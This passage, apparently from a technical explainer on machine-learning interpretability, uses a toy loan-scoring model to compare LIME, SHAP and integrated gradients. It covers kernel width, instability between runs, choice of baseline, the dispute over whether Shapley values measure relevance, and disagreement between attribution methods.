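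Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

### The refused loan

The loan model, F(a, b) = min(1, a + b), has only two features, so LIME can use every on/off combination of them. Turning a feature off means setting it to zero. The weights below are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy, not exact values of the exponential kernel.

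| Debt | Missed payments | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

Let c be the surrogate's intercept, u the coefficient for debt and v the coefficient for missed payments. The weighted squared error is smallest where its derivatives are zero, which gives three equations:

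- 2.1c + 1.5u + 1.5v = 1.75
- 1.5c + 1.5u + v = 1.5
- 1.5c + u + 1.5v = 1.25.

Their solution is u = 0.6, v = 0.1 and c = 1/3. LIME thus attributes 0.6 to debt and 0.1 to missed payments.

Missed payments get such a small coefficient because they make no difference while the debt is present (the first two rows). They add 0.5 once the debt is gone, but those rows have less weight in the fit. Since one coefficient is fitted to both situations, it ends up closer to 0 than to 0.5.

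Integrated gradients gave 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to the applicant's score of 1. LIME's coefficients add up to 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is in the intercept, which is the surrogate's score for an applicant with no debt and no missed payments. The model itself scores that applicant 0. Anyone who reads LIME's coefficients as shares of the score will therefore find part of it missing.

### Kernel width

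Suppose the program samples near the applicant instead of switching features off. It draws debts between 1.9 and 2.1 and missed payments between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible sum is 2.3, so the model returns 1 every time. The best linear fit is therefore flat and gives both features a weight of zero, the same result as the gradient.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) show in *S-LIME* that as the samples get closer to the case, the coefficients approach the gradient wherever the model has one. For random forests, which are flat between jumps, the coefficients become zero. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) add in *GLIME* that fitting a linear model to equally weighted copies of the case with random Gaussian noise is equivalent to SmoothGrad. If the noise in the loan case has a standard deviation of 1 on each feature, about 14% of the copies fall below the cap, and both coefficients are about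 0.14. They are equal because they are now rates of change per unit, not contributions measured against zero.

Narrowing the kernel while still switching features on and off has a different effect, because the samples stay where they are and only their weights change. If all four samples in the loan case have equal weight, debt gets a coefficient of 0.75 and missed payments 0.25. As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach 0.5 and 0, the drops in score from removing each feature alone. With the ridge penalty, both coefficients instead approach zero, because the altered copies have so little weight that the penalty outweighs the errors in fitting them.

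So the number for debt can be 0.75, 0.6, 0.5 or 0 for the same model and applicant, all correctly calculated, depending on the kernel width and the sampling method. A wide kernel averages over situations with and without the other feature, a narrow one mostly measures the effect of removing one feature at a time, and sampling close to the applicant measures the effect of small changes. Readers need to know the width and the sampling method to tell which of these the number describes.

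The same thing happens with real data. When Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest that classifies wines, a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero, and moving from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Garreau and von Luxburg found coefficients that changed sign as the width varied. An applicant could therefore be told that the same feature counted in their favour or against them, depending on the width.

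*BayLIME* (2020) states that there is no effective way to find the best kernel setting. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, which avoids the region where coefficients vanish or flip, and they consider the software's default for tables satisfactory. But with an infinitely wide kernel and four ranges per column, a feature's coefficient is 4/3 of the difference between the model's average output for samples in the applicant's range of that feature and its average output for all samples. The applicant's other features then have no effect on the coefficient, so the explanation describes how the model treats high debt in general rather than how high debt affected this application. KernelSHAP runs almost the same regression but takes its weights from Shapley values, so there is no width to choose.

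### Different runs, different answers

Two features that can each be kept or changed give four combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so LIME has to use a random sample of them. A second run draws a different sample and may return different coefficients.

Tan and colleagues measured this on 100 photographs with the default width for images, 0.25. They ran LIME with ten random seeds and compared the lists of the 20 most important superpixels. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two lists shared only about 11 of their 20 superpixels, which is a Jaccard index of about 0.4. The index is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

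They traced the problem to the weights. In an image with 20 superpixels, a copy with one superpixel switched off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half of them off, as random copies usually have, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all the samples therefore have almost no effect on the fit, so the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero and their order is random.

Repeating the run is the obvious way to detect instability. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) defines two scores from 0 to 100 for comparing the repeated runs. The first measures how consistently the runs select the same features. The second measures how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs, and it is lenient because two wide intervals that barely touch count as agreement.

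Visani and colleagues tried the scores on a boosted-tree model trained on loan data pooled from several Italian financial institutions. For one borrower, ten runs with well-chosen settings gave consistent explanations, led by a credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. With a badly chosen kernel width and penalty, the explanations for the same borrower varied widely between runs. The whole check took about ten seconds on a laptop, so a lender has little reason to skip it. They had first cut the data to 20 features, because LIME gave similar, low coefficients to nearly every feature in a model with 100. In so many dimensions, all samples are about equally far from the applicant, so the kernel can't separate near samples from far ones.

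Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. A lender that did so would get the same explanation every time, but that explanation would still depend on an arbitrary number. Hjuler and colleagues had a good reason to fix the seed, because they wanted to expose two speech models to the same alterations.

The stability of LIME's explanations also varies with the model. On a German credit dataset, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports a stability score of 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting. LIME was less stable than SHAP overall.

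Later variants reduce or remove the randomness. DLIME replaces artificial samples with real training cases similar to the one being explained. This removes the randomness, but the fit can be poor where there are few such cases. BayLIME uses prior knowledge about the coefficients to make them more stable, though *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) warns that wrong priors can bias the result.

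Tan and colleagues account for closeness when drawing samples, so every sample has equal weight. Their explanations stabilized after 200 to 400 samples, but agreement between runs can be misleading. One of their two main versions keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At the default width, this switches a given superpixel off about once in nine million draws, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly all be the original photograph. The runs would then agree perfectly without explaining anything. The other version, which adds random noise to the case, doesn't have this problem.

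### Applicants who could not exist

By default, LIME samples each column of a table separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the samples therefore lose even strong correlations between features in the training data. An artificial applicant may be 21 years old with 30 years in the same job. The model was not trained on anyone like this, so nothing ensured a sensible score, but the surrogate is still fitted to that score. In the loan case, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would give about three in ten artificial applicants a negative number of missed payments.

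Correlation between features also makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Each coefficient describes how the output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) consider that unrealistic for features that tend to change together. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, they applied LIME to models that use features such as high cholesterol and body mass index to identify people who have had a heart attack.

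Repeat runs and measures of fit won't reveal this fault, because a surrogate can imitate the model consistently and closely on people who could not exist. Finding it requires comparing the samples with real applicants. Several variants of LIME try to draw more realistic samples. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes some that learn the distribution of the data and then sample from it, and one for text that replaces words with similar words instead of deleting them. These need representative data, which an outsider who can only query the model may not have.

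### When the surrogate fits badly

LIME returns a ranked list of coefficients even when a linear formula poorly approximates the model near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly curved even there. They suggested estimating how well the formula fits and showing the user that estimate.

The usual measure is the local R²,

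R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of the surrogate) / (weighted squared variation of the model's outputs).

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate imitates the model perfectly on the samples, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. For the loan table, the weighted error is 1/60 and the weighted variation is 1/6, so R² is 0.9. The surrogate is still wrong by a third of a point about the applicant with no debt and no missed payments, but this hardly affects R² because that sample has a weight of only 0.1. If all the samples are very close to the applicant being explained, the model's outputs don't vary and R² is undefined, even though the flat surrogate fits perfectly.

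LIME's software calculates R², but a bar chart of coefficients can easily omit it. R² can be very low. For two wines that Gaudel and colleagues examined, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs at any width. Tan and colleagues found R² values near zero for photographs at the default width.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) use R² to choose the kernel width in *OptiLIME*. They found that a wider kernel makes the explanation more stable but lowers R², so their program searches for the widest kernel that keeps R² at or above a level set by the user, such as 0.9. They tried it on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 clinical features. The surrogates showed how the effect of age differed between patients, as local explanations should. The estimated effect of a further year was 3.56 points for one patient at 65 and 0.79 points for another at 49.

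Their finding that narrow kernels fit better seems to contradict the near-zero R² that Tan and colleagues report for narrow kernels. The ridge penalty probably accounts for much of the difference. The *OptiLIME* paper shows that the penalty badly distorts narrow fits and argues for dropping it, because ridge regression is meant for noisy data and a model's answers to queries contain no noise. The type of sample matters too, since on/off samples don't move closer to the case when the kernel narrows, and there may be no samples nearby to fit.

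Other variants change the surrogate or the samples. LORE uses a decision tree and can also produce counterfactuals. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* proposes a tree built as a neural network, which follows curved models more closely but takes more computation. Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces coefficients with if-then rules. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes US-LIME, which concentrates its samples near both the case and the decision boundary. This seems sensible for a refused applicant, since the decision would change at the boundary.

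It is hard to say which variant is best. Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 and found no public code for half of the work they covered. Many of the papers compare their method only with the original LIME, not with other variants that address the same fault. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists among LIME's limitations results that change between runs, samples that ignore dependencies between features, and the difficulty of choosing a width. It also found that LIME struggles to identify the locally important features of a model made of separate pieces. The capped loan score is a simple model of this type.

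## Computing a SHAP explanation

SHAP starts from a rule for dividing a total among contributors, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Unlike LIME, SHAP has no kernel width to choose.

### Dividing a payoff

Suppose n players earn a payoff together. A *value function* v gives the payoff v(S) that each group S of players, called a *coalition*, would earn without the others. The problem is to divide the full group's payoff fairly.

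The players could join one at a time, with each receiving the amount by which the payoff rises on joining. But the result depends on the order. If two players do overlapping work, whoever joins first gets all the credit for it. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain player i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is what i adds to S. With three players, for example, a given player joins first in 1/3 of the orders, last in 1/3, and second, after one particular other player, in 1/6.

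### The refused loan

In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the model's score. With the zero baseline, a feature that has not joined yet has the value 0. The loan model, min(1, a + b), gives a score of 0 with neither feature, 1 with the debt of 2 alone, 0.5 with the missed payments of 0.5 alone, and 1 with both. Two features can join in two orders:

| Order | Debt adds | Missed payments add |
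|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payments first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The SHAP values are therefore 0.75 for debt and 0.25 for missed payments, which add up to the applicant's score of 1. Integrated gradients gave 0.8 and 0.2 because it raises both features together along a straight line. SHAP instead raises one feature fully and then the other, and averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders.

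LIME also gave 0.75 and 0.25 when all four samples had equal weight, but only because there are two features. With equal weights, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the plain average of what that feature adds to each coalition of the others. The Shapley value averages the same additions, with equal weights for two features but unequal weights for three or more.

### The axioms

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four of the following properties, which closely match properties of integrated gradients. *Efficiency* is the same property as completeness, and *additivity* is linearity applied to a sum of two payoffs. *Symmetry* means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares. *Dummy* means that a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

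These properties are enough to work out the loan case without considering any orders. In all four cases, the model's score is the sum of two payoffs. The first is 0.5 if the debt is present, the second is 0.5 if at least one of the two features is present, and each is 0 otherwise. Missed payments are a dummy in the first payoff, so debt gets the whole 0.5. The two features are symmetric in the second, so each gets 0.25. Adding the shares again gives 0.75 for debt and 0.25 for missed payments. Every value function can be split into simple pieces like these, which is why only one rule has all four properties.

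Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms. Without it, a lender could give dummy features nothing and divide the score equally among the others, which would attribute 0.5 to each feature of the refused applicant. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. It is easy to defend for a random forest. The forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, and additivity makes its SHAP values the average of the trees' SHAP values. The axiom is harder to justify for a model that isn't a sum of parts.

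Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They replaced symmetry and additivity with *consistency*, which means that if a lender changes its model so that debt adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, the attribution to debt must not fall. They showed that LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods express an explanation as a sum of one number per feature, and that only Shapley values make such a sum both consistent and exact. LIME's coefficients for the refused loan add up to 0.7, so they are not exact.

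Lundberg and Lee also tested the rule against people's intuitions. In one story, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5, because the prize depended on the best score. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The most common answers from the 52 participants agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. But sharing prize money is the kind of problem Shapley's rule was made for, so the result doesn't show that people understand a refused loan in the same way.

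### From one baseline to many

SHAP usually compares the applicant with a *background set*, such as 100 past applicants, instead of a single baseline. The value of a coalition is the model's average score when the features in the coalition keep the applicant's values and the other features take their values from each member of the background set in turn. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the background set.

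For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's weight in the model. An applicant with an average debt gets zero for debt, however heavily the model weights it. Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP values as an answer to the question "why this score rather than the average?" and point out that the average may not be a score that anyone could expect. If half of all applicants score 0 and half score 1, nobody scores 0.5.

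### KernelSHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every model. A simple way to estimate them is to draw random orders of the features, switch the features in each order from background values to the applicant's values one at a time, and average the changes in the score for each feature.

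KernelSHAP makes better use of its queries. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if the program drops the complexity penalty and gives a sample with k of the n features present the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The table compares these weights with LIME's for four features, a kernel width of 1 and the usual straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros.

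| Features present | LIME's weight | KernelSHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.02 | infinite |

LIME's weights fall steadily as samples become less like the applicant. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so a sample with only one feature present counts as much as a sample with only one feature missing. KernelSHAP also gives infinite weight to the sample with every feature present and the sample with none, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the applicant and on the baseline.

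In the loan case, this fixes the intercept at 0 and makes the two coefficients add up to 1, so if the coefficient for debt is u, the one for missed payments is 1 − u. The two remaining samples have equal weight. With the debt alone, the model's score is 1 and the surrogate's is u, so the error is 1 − u. With the missed payments alone, the model's score is 0.5 and the surrogate's is 1 − u, so the error is u − 0.5. The sum of the squared errors is smallest at u = 0.75, which is the Shapley value for debt.

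With many features, the program has to sample coalitions, so two runs can give different values. But the estimates approach a single set of values as the sample grows. Lundberg and Lee explained a prediction from each of two decision trees, repeating the estimate 200 times for each number of model queries. KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than sampling random feature orders to reach the same accuracy. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

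KernelSHAP requires a lot of computation because it must evaluate each coalition against the whole background set. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background applicants, one explanation takes 200,000 predictions.

### Versions that read the model

TreeSHAP avoids this computation by using the structure of the trees. Suppose a tree tests whether debt exceeds 1 and then, in each branch, tests missed payments. To find the value of the coalition that contains only missed payments, TreeSHAP follows both debt branches and weights each by the share of training borrowers who took it. If 20% had debts above 1, and the applicant's missed payments lead to a score of 0.9 in that branch and 0.4 in the other, the value is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. TreeSHAP covers all coalitions without listing them, which makes it practical for large forests and boosted trees.

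The results are exact for the chosen value function, but Günther and colleagues prove that, while SHAP values are informative about shallow trees, they are not informative about trees of unrestricted depth.

For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and combines them approximately in a backward pass, as DeepLIFT does. In the loan network, the ReLU has a single input and every other step is linear, so Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT perform the same calculation. With the zero baseline, Deep SHAP returns 0.8 and 0.2, while the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25.

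The SHAP family therefore includes both query-only and white-box methods. A lender that rents its model from a supplier can run KernelSHAP but not TreeSHAP or Deep SHAP. TreeSHAP is a white-box method but not literally a gradient method, because it uses the tests in the trees rather than derivatives.

### Two ways to remove a feature

Most models can't accept an application with a blank field, so the program has to fill in the features outside the coalition. The two common ways to do this can give different SHAP values for the same applicant.

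*Interventional removal* draws the missing features from their overall distribution, ignoring the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

*Observational removal* draws them from cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values for the features in S, and E for an average. The two formulas give the same value if the features are independent.

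Suppose half of a lender's past borrowers have a debt of 2 and missed payments of 0.5, like the refused applicant, and the other half have no debt and no missed payments. The average score is 0.5, so either kind of explanation divides up the half-point difference between the applicant's score and the average.

| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
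| Score with only debt known | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only missed payments known | 0.75 | 1 |
| Score with both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of debt | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of missed payments | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the third row. Interventional removal combines the missed payments of 0.5 with a debt of 2 half the time and no debt the other half, which gives an average score of 0.75. Observational removal uses the fact that everyone with missed payments also has the debt, so the score is always 1.

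Interventional removal therefore measures how the model's score responds when someone replaces these inputs, while observational removal measures how much learning this value changes the score one should expect. If the lender's model were min(1, a), which ignores missed payments, interventional removal would give missed payments zero credit, but observational removal would still give them 0.25. For the same reason, observational removal can give credit to a protected attribute that the model never reads.

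Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the observational formula, but KernelSHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore classify it as an interventional method. The original TreeSHAP estimates observational values from the training counts stored in the trees, though it can't credit a feature that no tree uses. TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, so the name alone doesn't show which calculation was used.

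#### Correlated features

Like LIME's sampling, interventional removal creates applicants who could not exist. In the example above, no borrower has missed payments without debt, but the score for such a borrower affects both SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues describe a worse case, in which one feature is the product of two others. A lender that records debt, income and the ratio of debt to income would have the same problem. Replacing the ratio alone makes the three figures inconsistent, and nothing in the model's training makes its score for such an application reliable.

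*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) prefers observational removal for this reason. It also argues that the main advantage of interventional removal, which is that unused features always receive an attribution of zero, matters little in practice because complex models tend to use every feature to some degree.

Observational removal is harder to compute because it requires the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. Someone has to build a second model of how the features are related, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

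With observational removal, SHAP values also depend on what counts as a feature. Suppose nearly all borrowers have no debt and no missed payments, and the two features are independent. The refused applicant's SHAP values are then very close to 0.75 for debt and 0.25 for missed payments with either kind of removal. The lender then adds a column that duplicates missed payments, which the model ignores. By a calculation that Kumar and colleagues set out, observational removal now gives debt 0.67 and each copy of missed payments 0.17. The total for missed payments has risen from 0.25 to 0.33, although no applicant's score has changed.

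One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes join before their effects, so that a copy gets no credit if it is known to result from the original. This requires causal knowledge that the lender may not have, and Kumar and colleagues consider that requirement a significant limitation.

Correlation between features also makes it risky to read SHAP values as facts about the world. Salih and colleagues applied SHAP to their four kinds of heart-attack model, all built from the same ten features of 1,500 UK Biobank participants. Several of the features were correlated. The models had comparable accuracy, but SHAP ranked the features differently across them. Body mass index came third in one model and last in two others. Models can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features from a correlated group, so the different rankings are not necessarily a fault in SHAP.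 But a doctor can't infer from one model's SHAP values how much body mass index matters to heart disease.

### The dispute over relevance

Even when features are independent and SHAP values are computed exactly, critics doubt that a feature's share of the payoff measures its relevance. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its features, each of which averages zero. For a case with the values 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, just as it would if both values were 1. The expected product is zero when only one feature is known, so the last feature added gets the whole score, and averaging over the orders splits it equally.

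People can't tell from a SHAP value which way to change a feature to raise their score. Take the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across the population with a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a SHAP value of +2. That person might try to raise x further, but the score is already at its maximum.

A more damaging criticism, from Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their collaborators, is that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that determines the prediction and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows this, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates it with two features that are each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the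 second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1.

Suppose all four combinations of the two features are equally likely, and we want to explain the output when both are 1. The average output is 0.75. Learning the first feature raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning the second feature instead raises it to 1.25, and then learning the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel, so SHAP assigns zero to the first feature and 0.25 to the second. But the first feature alone guarantees the output, so changing the second would make no difference.

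A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In the example, the only such set contains just the first feature.

The earliest counterexamples used only yes-or-no features and outputs. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extended them to features with more values and models with more classes. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended them further, to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so smoothness alone doesn't prevent the problem.

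The critics have changed their view of what is wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the value function and keeps Shapley's way of averaging. The proposed replacement value function sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

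For the refused loan, the replacement assigns 1 to debt and 0 to missed payments, because a debt of 2 guarantees a score of 1 for any number of missed payments. This is correct about the refusal, since clearing the missed payments would not have reversed it. But if there had been no debt, the missed payments would have raised the score to 0.5. SHAP's 0.25 reflects this effect, and the replacement leaves it out.

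The replacement is also fragile, because a guarantee has to hold for every permitted input, however rare. Suppose the lender's system allows the code −9 for an unknown number of missed payments. An applicant with a debt of 2 and this code would score −7, so the debt no longer guarantees anything. The values change to 0.5 each, even if no applicant has ever had the code.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their program for the corrected values, on eleven datasets. They measured how far the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first few. Their figures are more mixed than their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation. Average agreement was 0 for images of handwritten digits and below 0.1 for one insurance dataset, but 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, which has only four features to rank. Low agreement shows that the choice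 of value function matters on ordinary data as well as in constructed examples. It can't show which ranking is better, because the two programs measure different things.

Defenders of SHAP have mostly replied on practical grounds. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that cites SHAP's demonstrated effectiveness, its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations, and they reply that popularity can't establish rigour. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that SHAP and other methods usually give a coherent picture of a model when used together, but it calls this evidence anecdotal, and neither defence accounts for the counterexamples.

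A better reply is that the counterexamples refute a particular reading of SHAP values. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature with no influence gets zero, but a feature that gets zero may still have influence. In the two-feature model, the first feature's zero is the average of a gain and a loss, and the second feature does affect the output for other inputs. Both values are correct as averages, but they mislead anyone who takes zero to mean "irrelevant". The critics say SHAP scores are meant to be read that way, and a loan officer would probably read a bar chart the same way. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) likewise finds that the axioms leave the meaning of Shapley values as measures of importance ambiguous.

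The dispute continued in July 2026, when Marques-Silva (2026), in the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, called rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP a myth. Two months later, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offered a way to resolve part of it. They argue that no definition of relevance is correct for every purpose, so anyone who reports importance should first specify what it would mean for a feature to have none. It could mean that the model's output never depends on the feature or, in a weaker sense, that the output doesn't depend on it near the case in question.

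Debt and missed payments are both relevant to the refused loan by the first definition, but neither is by the second, because the score is flat around the applicant. Under the critics' definition, a guarantee of the same score, only debt is relevant. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that analysts should not swap methods, or benchmark them against each other, unless the methods measure the same kind of relevance. A bank that finds a SHAP value of zero for a feature therefore can't tell the applicant, on that evidence alone, that the feature played no part in the decision.

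## Choosing a method when the explanations disagree

The refused applicant, who has a debt of 2 and missed payments of 0.5, now has four different explanations for the same score of 1. Three of them compare the application with a baseline of no debt and no missed payments, while the fourth, the plain gradient, needs no baseline.

| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast would the score change if this feature changed slightly? |
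| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.2 | If both features rose together from zero to the applicant's values, how much of the rise in the score would come from each? |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.25 | If the features switched from zero to the applicant's values one at a time, how much would each add, on average over both orders? |
| LIME | 0.6 | 0.1 | Which coefficients best imitate the model on copies of the application with some features set to zero, if copies closer to the original count for more? |

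The explanations differ because they measure different things, not because any of them is mistaken or because the toy model's formula, min(1, a + b), is hidden. A loan officer therefore has to work out what the applicant wants to know before choosing among them. An applicant who asks what to change needs a counterfactual explanation instead.

For some applicants, most of the methods agree. Someone with a debt of 0.3 and missed payments of 0.2 scores 0.5, and integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all attribute 0.3 to debt and 0.2 to missed payments. They agree because, below the cap, each feature adds the same amount whatever the value of the other. The plain gradient gives 1 for both features because it measures how fast the score changes with each feature rather than each feature's share of the score. More generally, integrated gradients and SHAP agree if they use the same baseline and the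 model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature. If they differ despite using the same baseline, and both calculations are accurate, some of the features must interact.

### Changing the baseline

Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with a typical approved one, who has a debt of 0.5, no missed payments and a score of 0.5. The explanation now has to account for a difference of only half a point between their scores.

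For integrated gradients, the two features sum to 0.5 + 2α along the straight line and reach the cap when α = 0.25. The average rate for each feature is therefore 0.25. Debt has risen by 1.5, so it gets 0.375, and missed payments have risen by 0.5, so they get 0.125.

For SHAP, either change alone raises the approved applicant's score to 1. Whichever feature changes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each 0.25. With the zero baseline, debt's share was three times that of missed payments. With the approved applicant as the baseline, the two shares are equal, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same.

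The table adds a third baseline, an approved applicant with a debt of 0.1 and missed payments of 0.5. The first number in each pair is for debt. LIME uses the same sample weights throughout.

| Baseline | Its score | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 0, missed payments 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.1 |
| Debt 0.5, missed payments 0 | 0.5 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.1 |
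| Debt 0.1, missed payments 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 |

In the last row, every method gives missed payments zero because the two applicants have the same number of them. A bank that wanted to keep missed payments out of its explanations could choose this baseline, and every figure it published would still be correct. The bank therefore has to disclose and justify its choice of comparison. An approved applicant is a sensible comparison for someone who asks why others got a loan, if that applicant is typical of those the bank approves. A developer who wants to see how the score builds up when every input starts at zero might prefer the zero baseline.

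In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if analysts hide the baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) likewise advises reporting the baseline with the attribution.

*FRInGe* (2026) describes averaging integrated gradients over many baselines, which makes the result depend less on any single one. Someone still has to decide whose applications to include. If the bank used only applicants very similar to the refused one, nearly all of them would also score 1, and the attributions would shrink to almost nothing, as with the plain gradient. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, where using a background of similar states addresses nearly the same question as using a gradient.

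### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed, and nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

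Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods. One of their models was a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk categories from seven features of 4,937 defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so a feature near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Too few samples can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because they increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, and with seven features they could calculate KernelSHAP exactly from all 128 coalitions.

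Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the first pair disagreed with the second. This is expected from their definitions, because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contributions.

Disagreement was stronger on German credit data with 20 features, and stronger still on news text. On photographs, it depended on whether the methods ranked regions of the image (superpixels) or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the single-pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

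To find out how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was on offer, and gradient times input in 7.0%. The most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper, and that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition. The second reason is worrying because, if a model relies on something it shouldn't, the explanation that reveals this will often be the less intuitive one. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

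One response has been to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. That may make the resulting model easier to explain, but it doesn't help a bank explain decisions its existing model has already made.

Sarpong and Commey propose checking for simpler causes first:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output, such as the raw score or the probability, and use the same features.
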